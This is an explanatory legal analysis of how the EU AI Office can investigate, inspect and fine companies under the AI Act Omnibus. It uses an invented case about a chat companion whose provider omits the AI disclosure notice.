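| Clear (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly clear (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Unclear (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany's July law would bring the first group to ten. The two lists measure different things. According to the institute, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had designated authorities under national law, but they were not on the Commission's list in April. Spain had a working AI supervisory agency, but the law to complete the arrangements was still a draft.

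Even a "clear" rating may not mean that people have somewhere to complain. The institute lists Denmark as clear because of a law that took effect in August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had not designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. This may be because the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act that applied at the time, not the transparency duties that began a year later.

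In a country without a market surveillance authority, nobody can make a reasoned request, so no national body is entitled to an answer within four months. A receptionist in Vienna can still complain directly to the AI Office but has no right to a reply by a fixed date. If a country has authorities but no contact point, those authorities can still send a simple request under Article 75a(2), which also has no deadline for an answer.

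An authority in another member state can partly fill the gap. Article 75(2a) does not limit a request to effects in the authority's own country, so the German agency could include complaints from Austria about the same assistant. It has no duty to include them, and its request would still have to show sufficient grounds.

If a country has no market surveillance authority, the AI Office can still investigate a provider on its own initiative, but it has no national authority to carry out fact-finding for it or help with a public body's data. It also has nobody to notify before it bans a system from that country's market. A company might cite the missing notice when challenging the ban, but the argument looks weak, because a government's failure to appoint an authority should not protect a product that breaks the Act.

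The lack of market surveillance authorities in some countries causes the most difficulty under Article 77. All 27 member states have named their fundamental rights bodies, and 62 of these bodies are in the six countries that had no market surveillance authority in June. The old text would have let them approach companies directly. Under the Omnibus, their requests about systems under national supervision go to the market surveillance authority, which may not exist. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a government that has not appointed one, but these often take years.

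## An investigation from first request to inspection

In this invented case, an American company with a worldwide annual turnover of €100 billion offers an assistant that runs on its own general-purpose model. In January 2027 it adds a chat companion called Emma, which has a photograph of a young woman and talks about its weekend. Some people reach Emma through social media advertisements that open straight into a conversation. Sixty of them, from five countries, complain to the AI Office that they thought they were talking to a person.

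The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The company thinks it is obvious because its app store listing and terms of use describe Emma as AI. The people who came through the advertisements saw neither. Since the company made both the model and the assistant, only the AI Office can investigate it under the Act. Its European marketing team works for a subsidiary in Amsterdam.

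### Powers borrowed from product law

Most of the AI Office's powers in this case come from another law, the Market Surveillance Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, 2019). Article 75a(1), which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, gives the Office the powers that national market surveillance authorities have under the Act. The Office also has the powers in two lists from the regulation. The table covers the list in Article 14(4) of the regulation.

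| Power | Possible use in this case | Where the Omnibus adds conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, data and technical information, including embedded software where necessary | Obtain every version of Emma's opening screen | Article 75a(3) |
| Demand information about suppliers, distribution, quantities and technically identical products | Find out which other companions use the same screen | Article 75a(3) |
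| Demand information that shows who owns a website | Identify who runs a site that advertises Emma | Article 75a(3) |
| Inspect without warning and enter business premises to find evidence | Search the Amsterdam office | Article 75a(4) |
| Start an investigation on its own initiative | Open the case even if nobody complains | Article 75a(2) |
| Require a company to end a breach or remove a risk | Require a notice at the start of every chat | Article 75c |
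| Ban, restrict, withdraw or recall a product if the company does not act | Take Emma off the EU market | Articles 75(1d) and 75c |
| Impose penalties | Fine the company | Article 75c |
| Obtain samples under a cover identity, examine them and reverse-engineer them | Talk to Emma through an ordinary account | None |
| If nothing else removes a serious risk, have online content taken down, a warning displayed or access blocked | Unlikely, since a missing notice is rarely a serious risk | None |

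Article 16(3) lists corrective measures. An authority can require a company to:

- bring the product into compliance
- keep it off the market
- withdraw or recall it at once and alert the public
- destroy it or make it unusable
- add clear warnings in the local language
- meet certain conditions before offering it
- alert the users at risk.

The drafters had physical goods in mind, but most of these measures have an equivalent for software. Making Emma unusable would mean switching it off. A proportionate remedy here would be to bring Emma into compliance by showing users a notice before their first message.

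### Why the AI Office cannot choose the easier power

On its own, Article 14(4), the source of the borrowed powers, would let the AI Office demand documents in an ordinary letter and enter any premises the company uses for its business, but Article 75a sets tighter conditions for both.

Under Recital 33, if the Omnibus has set conditions for a type of power, the AI Office cannot avoid them by relying on a related general power. It can still use types of power for which the Omnibus has set no conditions. Although this is only a recital, a court would probably follow it because it matches the legal principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one.

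The recital gives the corrective measures in Article 16(3) as an example of an unrestricted power, but it is unclear when the AI Office can use it. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority orders such measures after it has found a breach or a risk. In the Omnibus, Article 75c requires the Office to send the company its preliminary findings before it makes a finding of non-compliance. The company could therefore argue that the Office cannot order a change to Emma until it has completed that procedure. The Office could reply that the recital expressly leaves this power unrestricted.

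For a missing notice, the company's argument seems stronger, because nothing prevents the AI Office from following the normal steps. The Office's reading would matter more if an assistant were putting people in immediate danger. The Omnibus has no separate provision for interim measures, which are temporary orders an authority can make during a case.

### Before the formal opening

The AI Office can use its borrowed powers before it opens an investigation. Article 75a sets no minimum level of suspicion for this stage, although the general principle of proportionality still limits what the Office can do.

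The easiest first step is to try the product. An official in Lisbon could click on the advertisement, start a chat with Emma and record the screen. Anyone may do this with a free public app, but if the app asks for a name or a payment card, the sampling power lets the official use a cover identity. Repeating the test in several countries and on different phones would show whether the notice is missing everywhere or only from some versions.

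A literal reading of Article 75a(4) could hinder testing under a cover identity. The paragraph treats powers under Article 74(5), which covers taking samples remotely, as part of an inspection. Since the AI Office must tell a provider the subject and purpose of an inspection, the provider could argue that the Office had to announce its test. That cannot be the intended result, because the announcement would make a cover identity useless.

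### Opening the investigation

The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" to open an investigation. Sixty similar complaints and recordings that confirm them would very likely be enough. The company's argument that Emma is obviously a machine concerns whether the company broke the law, which the investigation is meant to establish.

The AI Office opens the investigation by a decision and must notify the company. Article 75a sets no deadline for opening or finishing the investigation. The company can offer binding commitments only once proceedings are under way.

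The company also learns from the notice that officials may come looking for evidence. To surprise the company, the AI Office should inspect before the formal opening or on the same day. In competition cases, the Commission usually inspects first and opens formal proceedings later.

The AI Office could also announce that it is investigating Emma, although it does not have to. Article 17 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which Article 75a applies to the Office, requires authorities to publish information that they consider relevant to protecting users, while respecting business secrets and personal data.

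### Simple requests and requests by decision

The recordings show that the notice is missing, but not why. To find out, the AI Office might ask the company for all versions of the opening screen, the number of users who arrived through advertisements, and the results of any tests with and without a notice.

It can ask by simple request or by decision. In either case, it must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

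The company doesn't have to answer a simple request, and the AI Office must tell it so. If it does answer, giving incorrect or misleading information can cost it up to 1% of worldwide turnover, which is €1 billion for this company. Staying silent is therefore safer at first than answering carelessly, but the company should then expect a decision. A full and accurate reply might persuade the Office that no investigation is needed.

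A company can also have good reasons to wait for a decision before answering. Its answer might include personal data, or documents it has promised an advertising agency to keep confidential. If the agency or a user later objects, the company has a better defence if it was legally required to hand over the material than if it did so voluntarily.

The Act is less clear about what happens if the company answers only some of the questions in a simple request. Under Article 75a(3), the warning in such a request covers "incorrect or misleading" answers, and only the warning in a decision adds "incomplete" ones. Article 75c(4), however, allows a fine for incomplete information in reply to any request. Article 75c(4) is better read narrowly, so that an incomplete reply to a simple request can be fined only if the gaps make the answers misleading. The company has no duty to answer a simple request,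 so it should be free to answer only part of it.

A decision obliges the company to answer, and the AI Office can penalise a refusal. The company normally has two months to ask the EU courts in Luxembourg to annul the decision. It must still answer on time while the case is pending, unless it also persuades the judges to suspend the obligation.

#### What a decision may demand

The Commission has sent both kinds of request in competition cases for decades, so those cases show what the courts are likely to accept. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit a breach. The AI Office could ask which text appeared on Emma's first screen in March, but it could not require the company to answer "Why did you deceive your users?"

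The AI Office must also explain what it suspects. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a long and detailed request because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely. Broad searches are possible if their purpose is clear. In 2023 the General Court upheld a request that required Meta to produce documents that matched a list of search terms. The AI Office might ask for all internal messages that contain both "Emma" and "disclosure".

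Access to source code is a harder question. Article 74(13) of the AI Act sets strict conditions for it, but these concern high-risk systems, and Emma is not one. The AI Office might instead rely on the borrowed power to demand embedded software. That would make an ordinary chatbot's code easier to obtain than a high-risk recruitment tool's, which makes little sense. The reasoning in recital 33 supports applying the stricter conditions to both.

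#### A right to be heard first

Article 75d gives companies the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, including at least 10 working days to comment before an authority takes a "measure, decision or order". On its face, this right applies even to a decision demanding information. Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for EU competition cases, grants a right to a prior hearing only before more serious steps, such as finding an infringement or imposing a fine (European Union, 2009).

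The AI Office borrows a power to inspect unannounced, and two weeks' notice would defeat its purpose, so Article 18 cannot sensibly require a hearing before an inspection. The Office could also use the exception for urgent cases, which lets it act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The company can reasonably claim its 10 days when a request is not urgent.

### Inspecting the company

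Suppose the company answers the decision but supplies no test results, and a former employee tells the AI Office that the marketing team ran a test in February. Half of the new users saw a notice, and the other half chatted for longer. A record of this test could show that the company left the notice out deliberately, which matters for the size of a fine. The AI Office would not need the record to prove that the notice was missing.

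Under Article 75a(4), the AI Office can inspect on site or remotely. During an inspection, its officials may:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine books, data and other material, wherever the company stores them
- take copies
- ask staff and representatives for explanations and record their answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

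The AI Office must tell the company what the inspection is about, what fines the company risks and that it can go to court. The Office can wait until its inspectors arrive to do this. Article 75a(4) does not explicitly require a formal decision, but it refers to the company's right to have "the decision" reviewed. Article 75c allows daily penalties only for resisting an inspection that the Office ordered by decision, so the Office would need a decision to compel the company.

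#### Whose premises?

The officials may enter the premises "of the operator concerned". Emma's provider is the American parent, but the Amsterdam office belongs to a subsidiary, which is a separate legal entity. This would hardly matter in competition law, because the Commission inspects whole undertakings. Article 75a uses the narrower word "operator", so the subsidiary's lawyers might object to the inspection.

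The AI Office could avoid the dispute by addressing the inspection decision to both companies. If the marketing staff use the assistant at work, the subsidiary is a deployer from the same undertaking as the provider, and the AI Office supervises it too.

The Commission cannot search the marketing director's home, because Article 75a(4) covers only business premises. The borrowed power in Article 14(4) covers any premises that a company uses for its business, which might include a home office, but recital 33 rules out using that power to get around this kind of limit. Regulation 1/2003 does allow the Commission to search the homes of directors and staff if it reasonably suspects that they keep relevant business records there and a national judge has agreed.

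Officials also cannot inspect the company's headquarters in California, but they may be able to obtain files stored there. During the inspection in Amsterdam, they can examine material "irrespective of the medium" that holds it. In a 2024 case under the EU's foreign subsidies law, the President of the General Court refused to suspend an order requiring the Dutch and Polish subsidiaries of the Chinese company Nuctech to hand over mailboxes on servers in China. The ruling was only interim, but it suggests that storing documents abroad offers limited protection if European staff can open them.

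#### Lawyers' letters

Neither Article 75a nor Article 75d mentions legal privilege, the rule that keeps a lawyer's advice confidential. The courts would probably apply their competition case law, which protects a company's communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area if the communications concern its defence. That case law does not protect advice from in-house lawyers, as the Court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), or, in principle, from lawyers qualified only in the United States. An email in which an in-house lawyer warned that Emma needed a notice could therefore become evidence against the company.

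#### Inspecting from a distance

The Omnibus does not define "remote inspection". Officials in Brussels might log in to the company's document system with an account the company creates for them, or question the marketing team by video. They would depend on the company's cooperation, since the power to inspect remotely does not appear to include breaking into its servers.

Remote searches are still only a proposed reform in competition law. McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids?*, a law firm's review of the proposals, reports that respondents to the Commission's consultation considered them more targeted than sending a company a list of search terms, but worried about data protection and intrusiveness. They wanted a clearly defined scope, a formal written decision and protection for legal privilege. Article 75a requires the AI Office to state the subject and purpose, but has no rules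 specifically for remote searches. The AI Office should probably issue a written decision for each remote inspection, because the first is likely to end up in court.

### What the national judge may check

Some countries require a judge's permission before officials can search a business. Article 75a does not, but if Dutch law requires it for this inspection, the AI Office must apply for it in the Netherlands. The Office can also apply as a precaution, for instance if it expects the company to lock its doors. If the company resists, the Dutch authority must help the Office carry out the inspection, with the police if necessary.

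The judge's task is narrow. The judge must promptly check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive in view of the subject of the investigation, and may ask the AI Office for detailed explanations of:

- its grounds for suspecting a breach
- how serious the suspected breach is
- how the company or person facing the search is involved.

The judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the AI Office's case file. Only the EU courts can decide whether the inspection decision is lawful.

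In Emma's case, the judge could ask why officials need to seal an entire office building for three days over a missing notice, and could refuse permission to seal it. But the judge could not refuse the inspection on the ground that another letter might have produced the same documents. This distinction is hard to maintain, because whether a measure is excessive often depends on whether a milder one would work.

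The rule comes from competition law. In *Roquette Frères*, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2002) held that a national court must be able to review coercive measures effectively, and that the Commission must explain its suspicions well enough to allow this. The national court has no right to see the evidence itself. Legislators later wrote this division of tasks into Regulation 1/2003, and Article 75a follows it closely.

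The procedure's weakness is that nobody fully reviews the inspection before it happens. The company can challenge it in the EU courts, but by then the officials will usually have read and copied its files. The Court of Justice accepts this because the later review covers both facts and law, and because the Commission cannot use what it found if the company wins. By contrast, *Multi-Level Administration, Inspections and Fundamental Rights* examines the inspection powers of several EU bodies, including the European Central Bank and the aviation safety agency, and argues that the remedies do not meet all the criteria of the European Court of Human Rights.

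That criticism also applies to the AI Office, especially to its remote inspections. Article 75a provides for a national judge's permission only for on-site inspections. Officials in Brussels who read thousands of a company's internal messages may intrude on it as much as those who visit its office, but no judge has to approve the search in advance.

### Access to the assistant and orders to keep data

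Article 75a(6) adds two powers well suited to software. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and to keep data and documents that the Office considers necessary for its assessment.

An access order could require the company to provide test accounts that make Emma treat the official as a new user in any member state. The company might also have to explain which part of the software controls whether a notice appears, and whether Emma has standing instructions to deny being a machine. These questions concern the system, and the AI Office has separate powers for the underlying model.

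An order to keep data is most useful early, before the company replaces the opening screen and deletes the old versions. The AI Office should be able to use these two powers before formally opening an investigation, because they are in Article 75a(6), which applies whenever the Office exercises its supervisory competence and does not mention an open investigation. The company might still object that the Office acted too soon, because Article 75a(2) allows it to act before a formal opening only in relation to "the powers referred to in paragraph 1". Here too, the Office would need to use the exception for urgent cases, because 10 working days' warning would give the company time to delete the data.

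Such an order should be specific. Emma's users may have told it about their health or marriages, and an order to keep every conversation would preserve far more personal data than a case about the first screen requires. The AI Office could limit the order to versions of the interface, test results and a sample of opening messages.

### Outside experts

Few officials know how to test whether an assistant misleads people. Article 75a(7) lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors, so it could ask a university team to test the company's claim that Emma is obviously software by measuring how many people realise this within five minutes. The paragraph requires independence but does not define it. Many specialists have worked for the company or its competitors, and the company would probably point this out.

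It is doubtful whether these experts may join an inspection, because the powers in Article 75a(4) belong to "the officials of the AI Office". The Digital Services Act is clearer, since its text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* provides for auditors and experts to assist at inspections. Regulation 1/2003 gives the inspection powers to officials and to "other accompanying persons authorised by the Commission". The AI Act has no similar words, so the company could object when an outside expert arrives. The AI Office could avoid the problem by having its own officials copy the files and the expert analyse them later.

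### Who pays for the investigation

The AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its work on "instances of non-compliance", including staff and technical resources. If the investigation of Emma cost €3 million, that would be 0.003% of the company's annual turnover. It would matter more to a start-up, whose bill might exceed the fine.

The phrase suggests that the company pays only if it broke the rules. If the AI Office closes the case without finding a breach, it should bear its own costs. The same probably applies if the Office accepts commitments, because that ends the case without a decision on whether there was a breach. The Omnibus sends fines to the EU's general budget but does not specify where reclaimed costs go, so it is unclear whether they would help fund the next investigation.

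### What the AI Office may do with the information

Emma might also break consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. The purpose limit in Article 75a(8) would prevent the AI Office from handing over the February test results for a consumer case, so a consumer authority would have to obtain them with its own powers.

The limit is still looser than the one in Regulation 1/2003, which ties documents to the particular investigation for which the Commission acquired them.

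Officials must limit their search to the subject of the inspection. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint before an earlier search. If the AI Office enters the Amsterdam office to look for evidence about Emma's notice, its officials should not look for messages about the model's training data. If they find such messages by chance, the Office has a better case for using them than the Commission would have in a competition investigation.

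### How close the powers are to competition law

The National Law Review compared the AI Office's new powers to those of European competition regulators. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* made the same comparison for the inspection powers in an earlier draft by the member states. The table shows how the new powers compare with those in Regulation 1/2003 and the *Digital Services Act* (2022).

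| | AI Act | Competition law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matches** | | | |
| Requests for information | Simple request or decision | Same | Same |
| National judge | Checks coercion, not necessity | Same | Same |
| **Differs** | | | |
| Who must supply information | Operators | Any undertaking | The platform and other businesses that may know about the breach |
| Voluntary interviews | No specific rule | Yes | Yes |
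| Remote inspections | Yes | No express power | No express power |
| Searches of homes | No | Yes, with a judge's permission | No |
| Separate power to order access to technical systems | Yes | No | Yes, to databases and algorithms |
| Interim measures | No separate provision | Yes | Yes |
| Costs | Companies that break the rules | No recovery from companies | Annual fee from all very large services |

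The comparison is accurate for the on-site inspection but less accurate for the rest of the investigation. The orders to provide access and keep data, and the use of outside experts, closely resemble those in Article 72 of the Digital Services Act. The undercover tests and the recovery of costs come from product law.

In some respects, the AI Office has weaker powers than the Commission has under the other two laws. For example, if an advertising agency ran the February test and kept the only copy of the results, the AI Office probably could not compel the agency to supply them, because the agency is not an operator of Emma. Under either of the other laws, the Commission could demand the results from the agency.

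Cartel members hide their agreements, so the Commission often needs a surprise search to prove they exist. But anyone who uses a chatbot can see its opening screen, and the AI Office could establish most of the facts about Emma with a few phones and a request for documents. It is more likely to need searches in cases about what a company knew or what it left out of its technical files.

Competition law may also move closer to the AI Act. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to propose a revision of Regulation 1/2003 in the third quarter of 2026 and expected agreement among the member states from 2027. Until such a revision takes effect, the AI Office has an express power that the Commission's competition investigators lack, to inspect remotely.

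## Commitments, non-compliance decisions and fines

In autumn 2027, the AI Office has recordings of Emma's opening screen and the results of the February test, in which users who saw no notice chatted longer. The company still says that Emma is obviously a machine. Under Articles 75b and 75c, the case can end in three ways.

| Ending | Finding of a breach | Fine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | No | None, unless the company later breaks them | The AI Office can reopen the case on three grounds |
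| Non-compliance decision | Yes | Up to €3 billion | The company must carry out any remedy and report on it |
| Closure | No | None | No express rule on reopening |

### Binding commitments

The company can offer commitments at any time during the proceedings. It might promise to show a notice before a user's first message, put the words "AI companion" in its advertisements, and send the AI Office test results every three months. If the AI Office accepts the offer, it adopts a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

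The company avoids a fine because, under Article 75c, fines accompany a non-compliance decision. It also avoids an official finding that users could rely on if they sued for compensation. The AI Office gets a working notice sooner and does not have to defend in court its view of what is "obvious".

A company's commitments can go further than what the Commission could order, as the Court of Justice accepted in *Alrosa* (2010), a competition case. For example, a commitment could cover the wording of Emma's advertisements, even though the transparency duty concerns the conversation with the system and may not cover an advertisement for it.

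Article 75b leaves out two parts of the competition procedure. Before the Commission makes commitments binding in a competition case, it must publish a summary and give outsiders at least a month to comment. The 60 people who complained about Emma have no right to comment under Article 75b, although the AI Office could consult them voluntarily. The competition rules also let the Commission limit commitments to a fixed period. Article 75b has no provision on duration, so the company would be wise to put an end date in its offer.

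If the commitments cannot ensure effective compliance, the AI Office must reject them in a reasoned decision, but only "when concluding the proceedings". Officials would probably tell the company before then if its offer was too weak.

### Reopening a case after commitments

The AI Office can reopen the case on any of these grounds:

- The facts have changed materially. For example, the company launches a voice version of Emma, and callers never see the written notice.
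- The company acts contrary to its commitments. For example, an update removes the notice on tablets.
- The company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For example, it told the AI Office that 2,000 people a month reached Emma through advertisements, when the true number was two million.

The AI Office can reopen the case on its own initiative or on request. Article 75b does not limit who may ask, so a user, a national authority or the company itself could make the request. The company might do so if a court later ruled that similar chat companions were obviously machines. But the AI Office could refuse, because the first ground for reopening covers changes in the facts, and a new ruling changes the understanding of the law.

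Breaking a commitment can also lead to a fine of up to €3 billion. The AI Office would have to send the company new preliminary findings first, but it would not have to prove that Emma's original screen broke the Act. In 2013, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for a similar failure in a competition case. Microsoft had promised to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, but a software update left out the choice screen for about 15 million users for 14 months. A company that makes a promise about Emma's first screen therefore has good reason to test that screen in every new release.

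### Preliminary findings and the structured dialogue

If the company offers no acceptable commitments, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings before establishing a breach. In these findings, the AI Office must explain the measures it is considering or thinks the company should take. For Emma, it would probably set out the recordings and the February test, explain why it does not consider Emma's nature obvious, and propose a notice before the first message.

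Article 75d then guarantees the company at least 10 working days to reply, which is a short time for a case that could end in a fine of €3 billion. For cases about models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets a minimum of 21 days. Neither Article 75c nor Article 75d provides for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

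The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company before requiring any measure, and the company can use it to propose commitments. The dialogue is most useful when the remedy is technically difficult to implement. For example, a written notice works on a phone but not on a speaker without a screen.

A company has a reason to wait for the preliminary findings before it offers commitments, because it will then know the case against it. Waiting is risky because the AI Office does not have to accept commitments, and it may be less willing to do so once it has done most of the work on the case.

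### A non-compliance decision

In a non-compliance decision, the AI Office establishes the breach and, where relevant, orders the company to correct it within a reasonable period. The company must tell the AI Office what measures it plans to take and, once they are in place, describe what it has done. The AI Office may also fine the company but does not have to.

The company might add the notice in June 2027, several months before the decision, and argue that there is nothing left to decide. Article 75c(1) partly supports this argument, because it applies where an operator "does not comply", in the present tense. However, Article 75c(8) starts the time limit for a continuing infringement on the day the infringement ends. That rule would make little sense if the AI Office could not penalise a breach that had already ended. The better view is that correcting Emma removes the need for an order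 and may reduce the fine, but does not prevent a decision.

### Closing the case without a breach

Suppose instead that a university team tests Emma for the AI Office and finds that 98 of 100 people who arrive through the advertisements recognise it as software before they type anything. The AI Office might then accept that Emma is obviously software. If it finds no grounds for a non-compliance decision, it must issue a decision closing the proceedings, which takes effect immediately.

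Article 75c does not list grounds for reopening a closed case. The AI Office could probably investigate again if the company changed Emma, because that would be new conduct. If the AI Office investigated the same conduct again, the company could invoke *ne bis in idem*, which also protects a company that a final decision has cleared.

It is unclear whether every closure would count as clearing the company. A decision that there are "no grounds" to find a breach might mean that the company obeyed the law, or only that the evidence was too weak. The company would have reason to ask the AI Office to state which.

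### How high a fine can go

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three maximum fines, each with a percentage of worldwide annual turnover and a fixed amount. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The table shows the maximum for three invented companies. The second has 800 employees, too many to qualify as a small mid-cap.

| Breach | €100 billion turnover | €200 million turnover | Start-up with €10 million turnover |
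|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (7% or €35 million) | €7 billion | €35 million | €700,000 |
| Most other breaches (3% or €15 million) | €3 billion | €15 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (1% or €7.5 million) | €1 billion | €7.5 million | €100,000 |

The second company risks a fine of 17.5% of its turnover for a prohibited practice, while the largest risks 7%. For large companies, the fixed amounts no longer affect the maximum fine once turnover reaches €500 million for the first two rows and €750 million for the third.

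Emma's missing notice belongs in the second row. If Emma also used deceptive techniques to push lonely users into ruinous spending, the company might be committing a prohibited practice, for which the maximum fine would be €7 billion.

The relevant turnover is probably that of the whole undertaking, including its parent company, because the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's maximum fines this way in *ILVA* (2025). Moving Emma to a small subsidiary would therefore not reduce the maximum fine.

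### Fines for duties that Article 99 does not list

Article 99(4) lists the duties whose breach can cost up to 3% of turnover, including transparency, but it leaves out several others. For companies under national supervision, the penalty for breaching those other duties depends on national law. For companies under the AI Office, Article 75c(4)(a) extends the 3% maximum to "any applicable provision" of the Act. This covers duties to:

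- take measures to support staff's AI literacy (Article 4)
- report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the AI Office (Article 75(1a))
- assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them (Article 27)
- explain certain decisions made with high-risk systems to the people affected (Article 86).

The literacy duty already applies, but the others will have practical effect only from December 2027. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for the fundamental rights assessment until 15 January 2027. The lender that scores customers inside its own group's very large marketplace may need the template. It uses a high-risk system, and the AI Office would supervise the lender if it or another company in the group were the system's provider.

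In theory, the €100 billion company risks a €3 billion fine if it does nothing to support AI literacy among its staff. This fits poorly with the legislators' reasons for softening that duty. In recital 8 of the Omnibus, they argued that strict literacy duties were a burden, and that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". A fine near the maximum is unrealistic, though, because the duty is now modest and penalties must be proportionate.

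One can still reasonably object that, under the rule, two companies that neglect the same training can face different penalties because one made its own model and the other licensed one, a difference that has nothing to do with the training. The best defence of the rule is that national penalty rules do not bind the AI Office, so without Article 75c(4)(a) it would have duties to enforce but could not fine companies for breaching them.

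### Refusing to answer and answering falsely

A company that ignores a decision of the AI Office faces the 3% maximum fine, and one that supplies misleading information faces the 1% maximum. If the AI Office demanded the February test results by decision, the company could be fined up to €3 billion for refusing and up to €1 billion for falsifying its answer.

The specific rule for false answers in Article 75c should prevail even if the AI Office tries to apply the higher maximum by treating a false answer as a failure to comply with its decision. The AI Office could still impose a larger fine for a deliberate lie than for a short delay, because the maximums do not determine the actual amounts.

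Competition law and the Digital Services Act both cap fines at 1% of turnover, whether a company refuses to answer a formal request or answers it falsely. Fines for refusing to cooperate can therefore be three times as high under the AI Act, although its maximum for most other breaches is lower than the 6% of turnover allowed under the Digital Services Act and the 10% allowed under competition law.

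### From the maximum to an actual fine

Article 75c refers to the factors in Article 99(7) for setting a fine, but contains no formula for calculating it. The factors include the seriousness and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, any financial gain, and the company's size, intentions and cooperation.

In Emma's case, the February test would probably be the most damaging evidence, because it suggests that the company knew what the notice did and left it out anyway. The company may also have made money from longer chats. In its favour, it could point to a quick correction and the absence of serious harm. If a consumer authority had already fined the company for the same conduct, the AI Office would have to take that into account.

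Fines under comparable laws have been far below the maximum. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million, about 0.15% of its turnover, under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for a first infringement. The same share of the invented company's turnover would be €150 million, a twentieth of the maximum for Emma's missing notice. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the two laws address different kinds of harm.

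### The daily penalty

The AI Office can use periodic penalty payments, or daily penalties, to make a company:

- submit to an investigation, or to an inspection ordered by decision
- answer a request for information made by decision
- give correct and complete answers during such an inspection
- carry out corrective measures, binding commitments or the terms of a non-compliance decision.

The list does not mention orders to give access to an AI system or to keep data. The AI Office could argue that obeying such orders is part of submitting to an investigation, but this would be harder to argue if it issued the orders before formally opening one. The Office could still fine the company for disobeying them.

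The maximum daily amount depends on an ambiguous phrase. The European Union capped the penalty for each day at "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the company's previous financial year. The phrase has two possible readings:

| Reading | Calculation | Maximum per day |
|---|---|---|
| "Average daily" applies to both income and turnover | €100 billion ÷ 365 × 5% | €13.7 million |
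| "Average daily" applies only to income | €100 billion × 5% | €5 billion |

The first reading is almost certainly correct. Under the second, 20 days of delay would cost the company its entire annual turnover, even though Article 75c requires daily penalties to be proportionate. The reference to average daily income would also be almost pointless if the AI Office could always choose the far larger annual figure.

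The Digital Services Act also supports the first reading. Its Article 76 uses the same ambiguous phrase for the Commission's penalties against very large platforms, but Article 52, which covers penalties by national authorities, clearly refers to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover or income. It is hard to see why the legislators would have let the Commission charge 365 times as much. The Commission also describes its own power as 5% of average daily worldwide turnover.

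Competition law has used that measure for decades. In 2006, the Commission charged Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days, for failing to give competitors complete technical information. Microsoft's annual turnover was then about $40 billion, so a daily penalty of 5% of annual turnover would have been about $2 billion.

Even on the first reading, the company could owe €548 million if it withheld the February test results for 40 days after the date set in the decision. Article 75c sets no limit on the total.

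Competition law and the Digital Services Act let the Commission reduce the final amount once a company complies. Article 75c has no such provision, but the proportionality requirement probably gives the AI Office the same option.

### Publication and review by the courts

The AI Office must publish its decisions to accept commitments, find a breach, impose a penalty or close a case. A company that settles through commitments therefore avoids a finding of breach, but the decision is still made public. The AI Office must name the parties and give the main content of the decision, including any penalties, while taking account of legitimate interests in confidentiality.

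Article 75d does not require the AI Office to publish preliminary findings, but the Office might announce them anyway, as the Commission did in the Meta case on scam advertisements.

The company can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and daily penalties, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount the AI Office set. They could reduce a €150 million fine to €50 million even if the AI Office was right about the breach.

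The EU courts can increase a fine, though they rarely do. In 2007, the court now called the General Court raised BASF's fine in a cartel case by €54,000, to about €35 million. A company that challenges only the amount of its fine therefore takes a risk, though usually a small one.

As with a request for information, the company would have to comply while the case was pending unless the judges suspended the order. In competition cases, the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of immediate payment of a fine.

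### Who may read the evidence

Before the AI Office adopts a non-compliance decision, the company has a right to see the case file. Under Article 75d, it does so through "negotiated disclosure". The company and the AI Office try to agree on who may read which documents and under what conditions, and the AI Office decides if they cannot agree.

The Emma file might contain a competitor's account of how it labels its own chat companions, or an advertising agency's prices. The invented company needs to know what evidence the AI Office has against it, but the competitor and the agency need to protect their business secrets.

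On 12 October 2026, the Commission published a draft implementing regulation with more detailed rules. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes nine articles on access to evidence, the protection of business secrets and the time limits for imposing and collecting fines. Under the draft, companies could access the file only through outside advisers.

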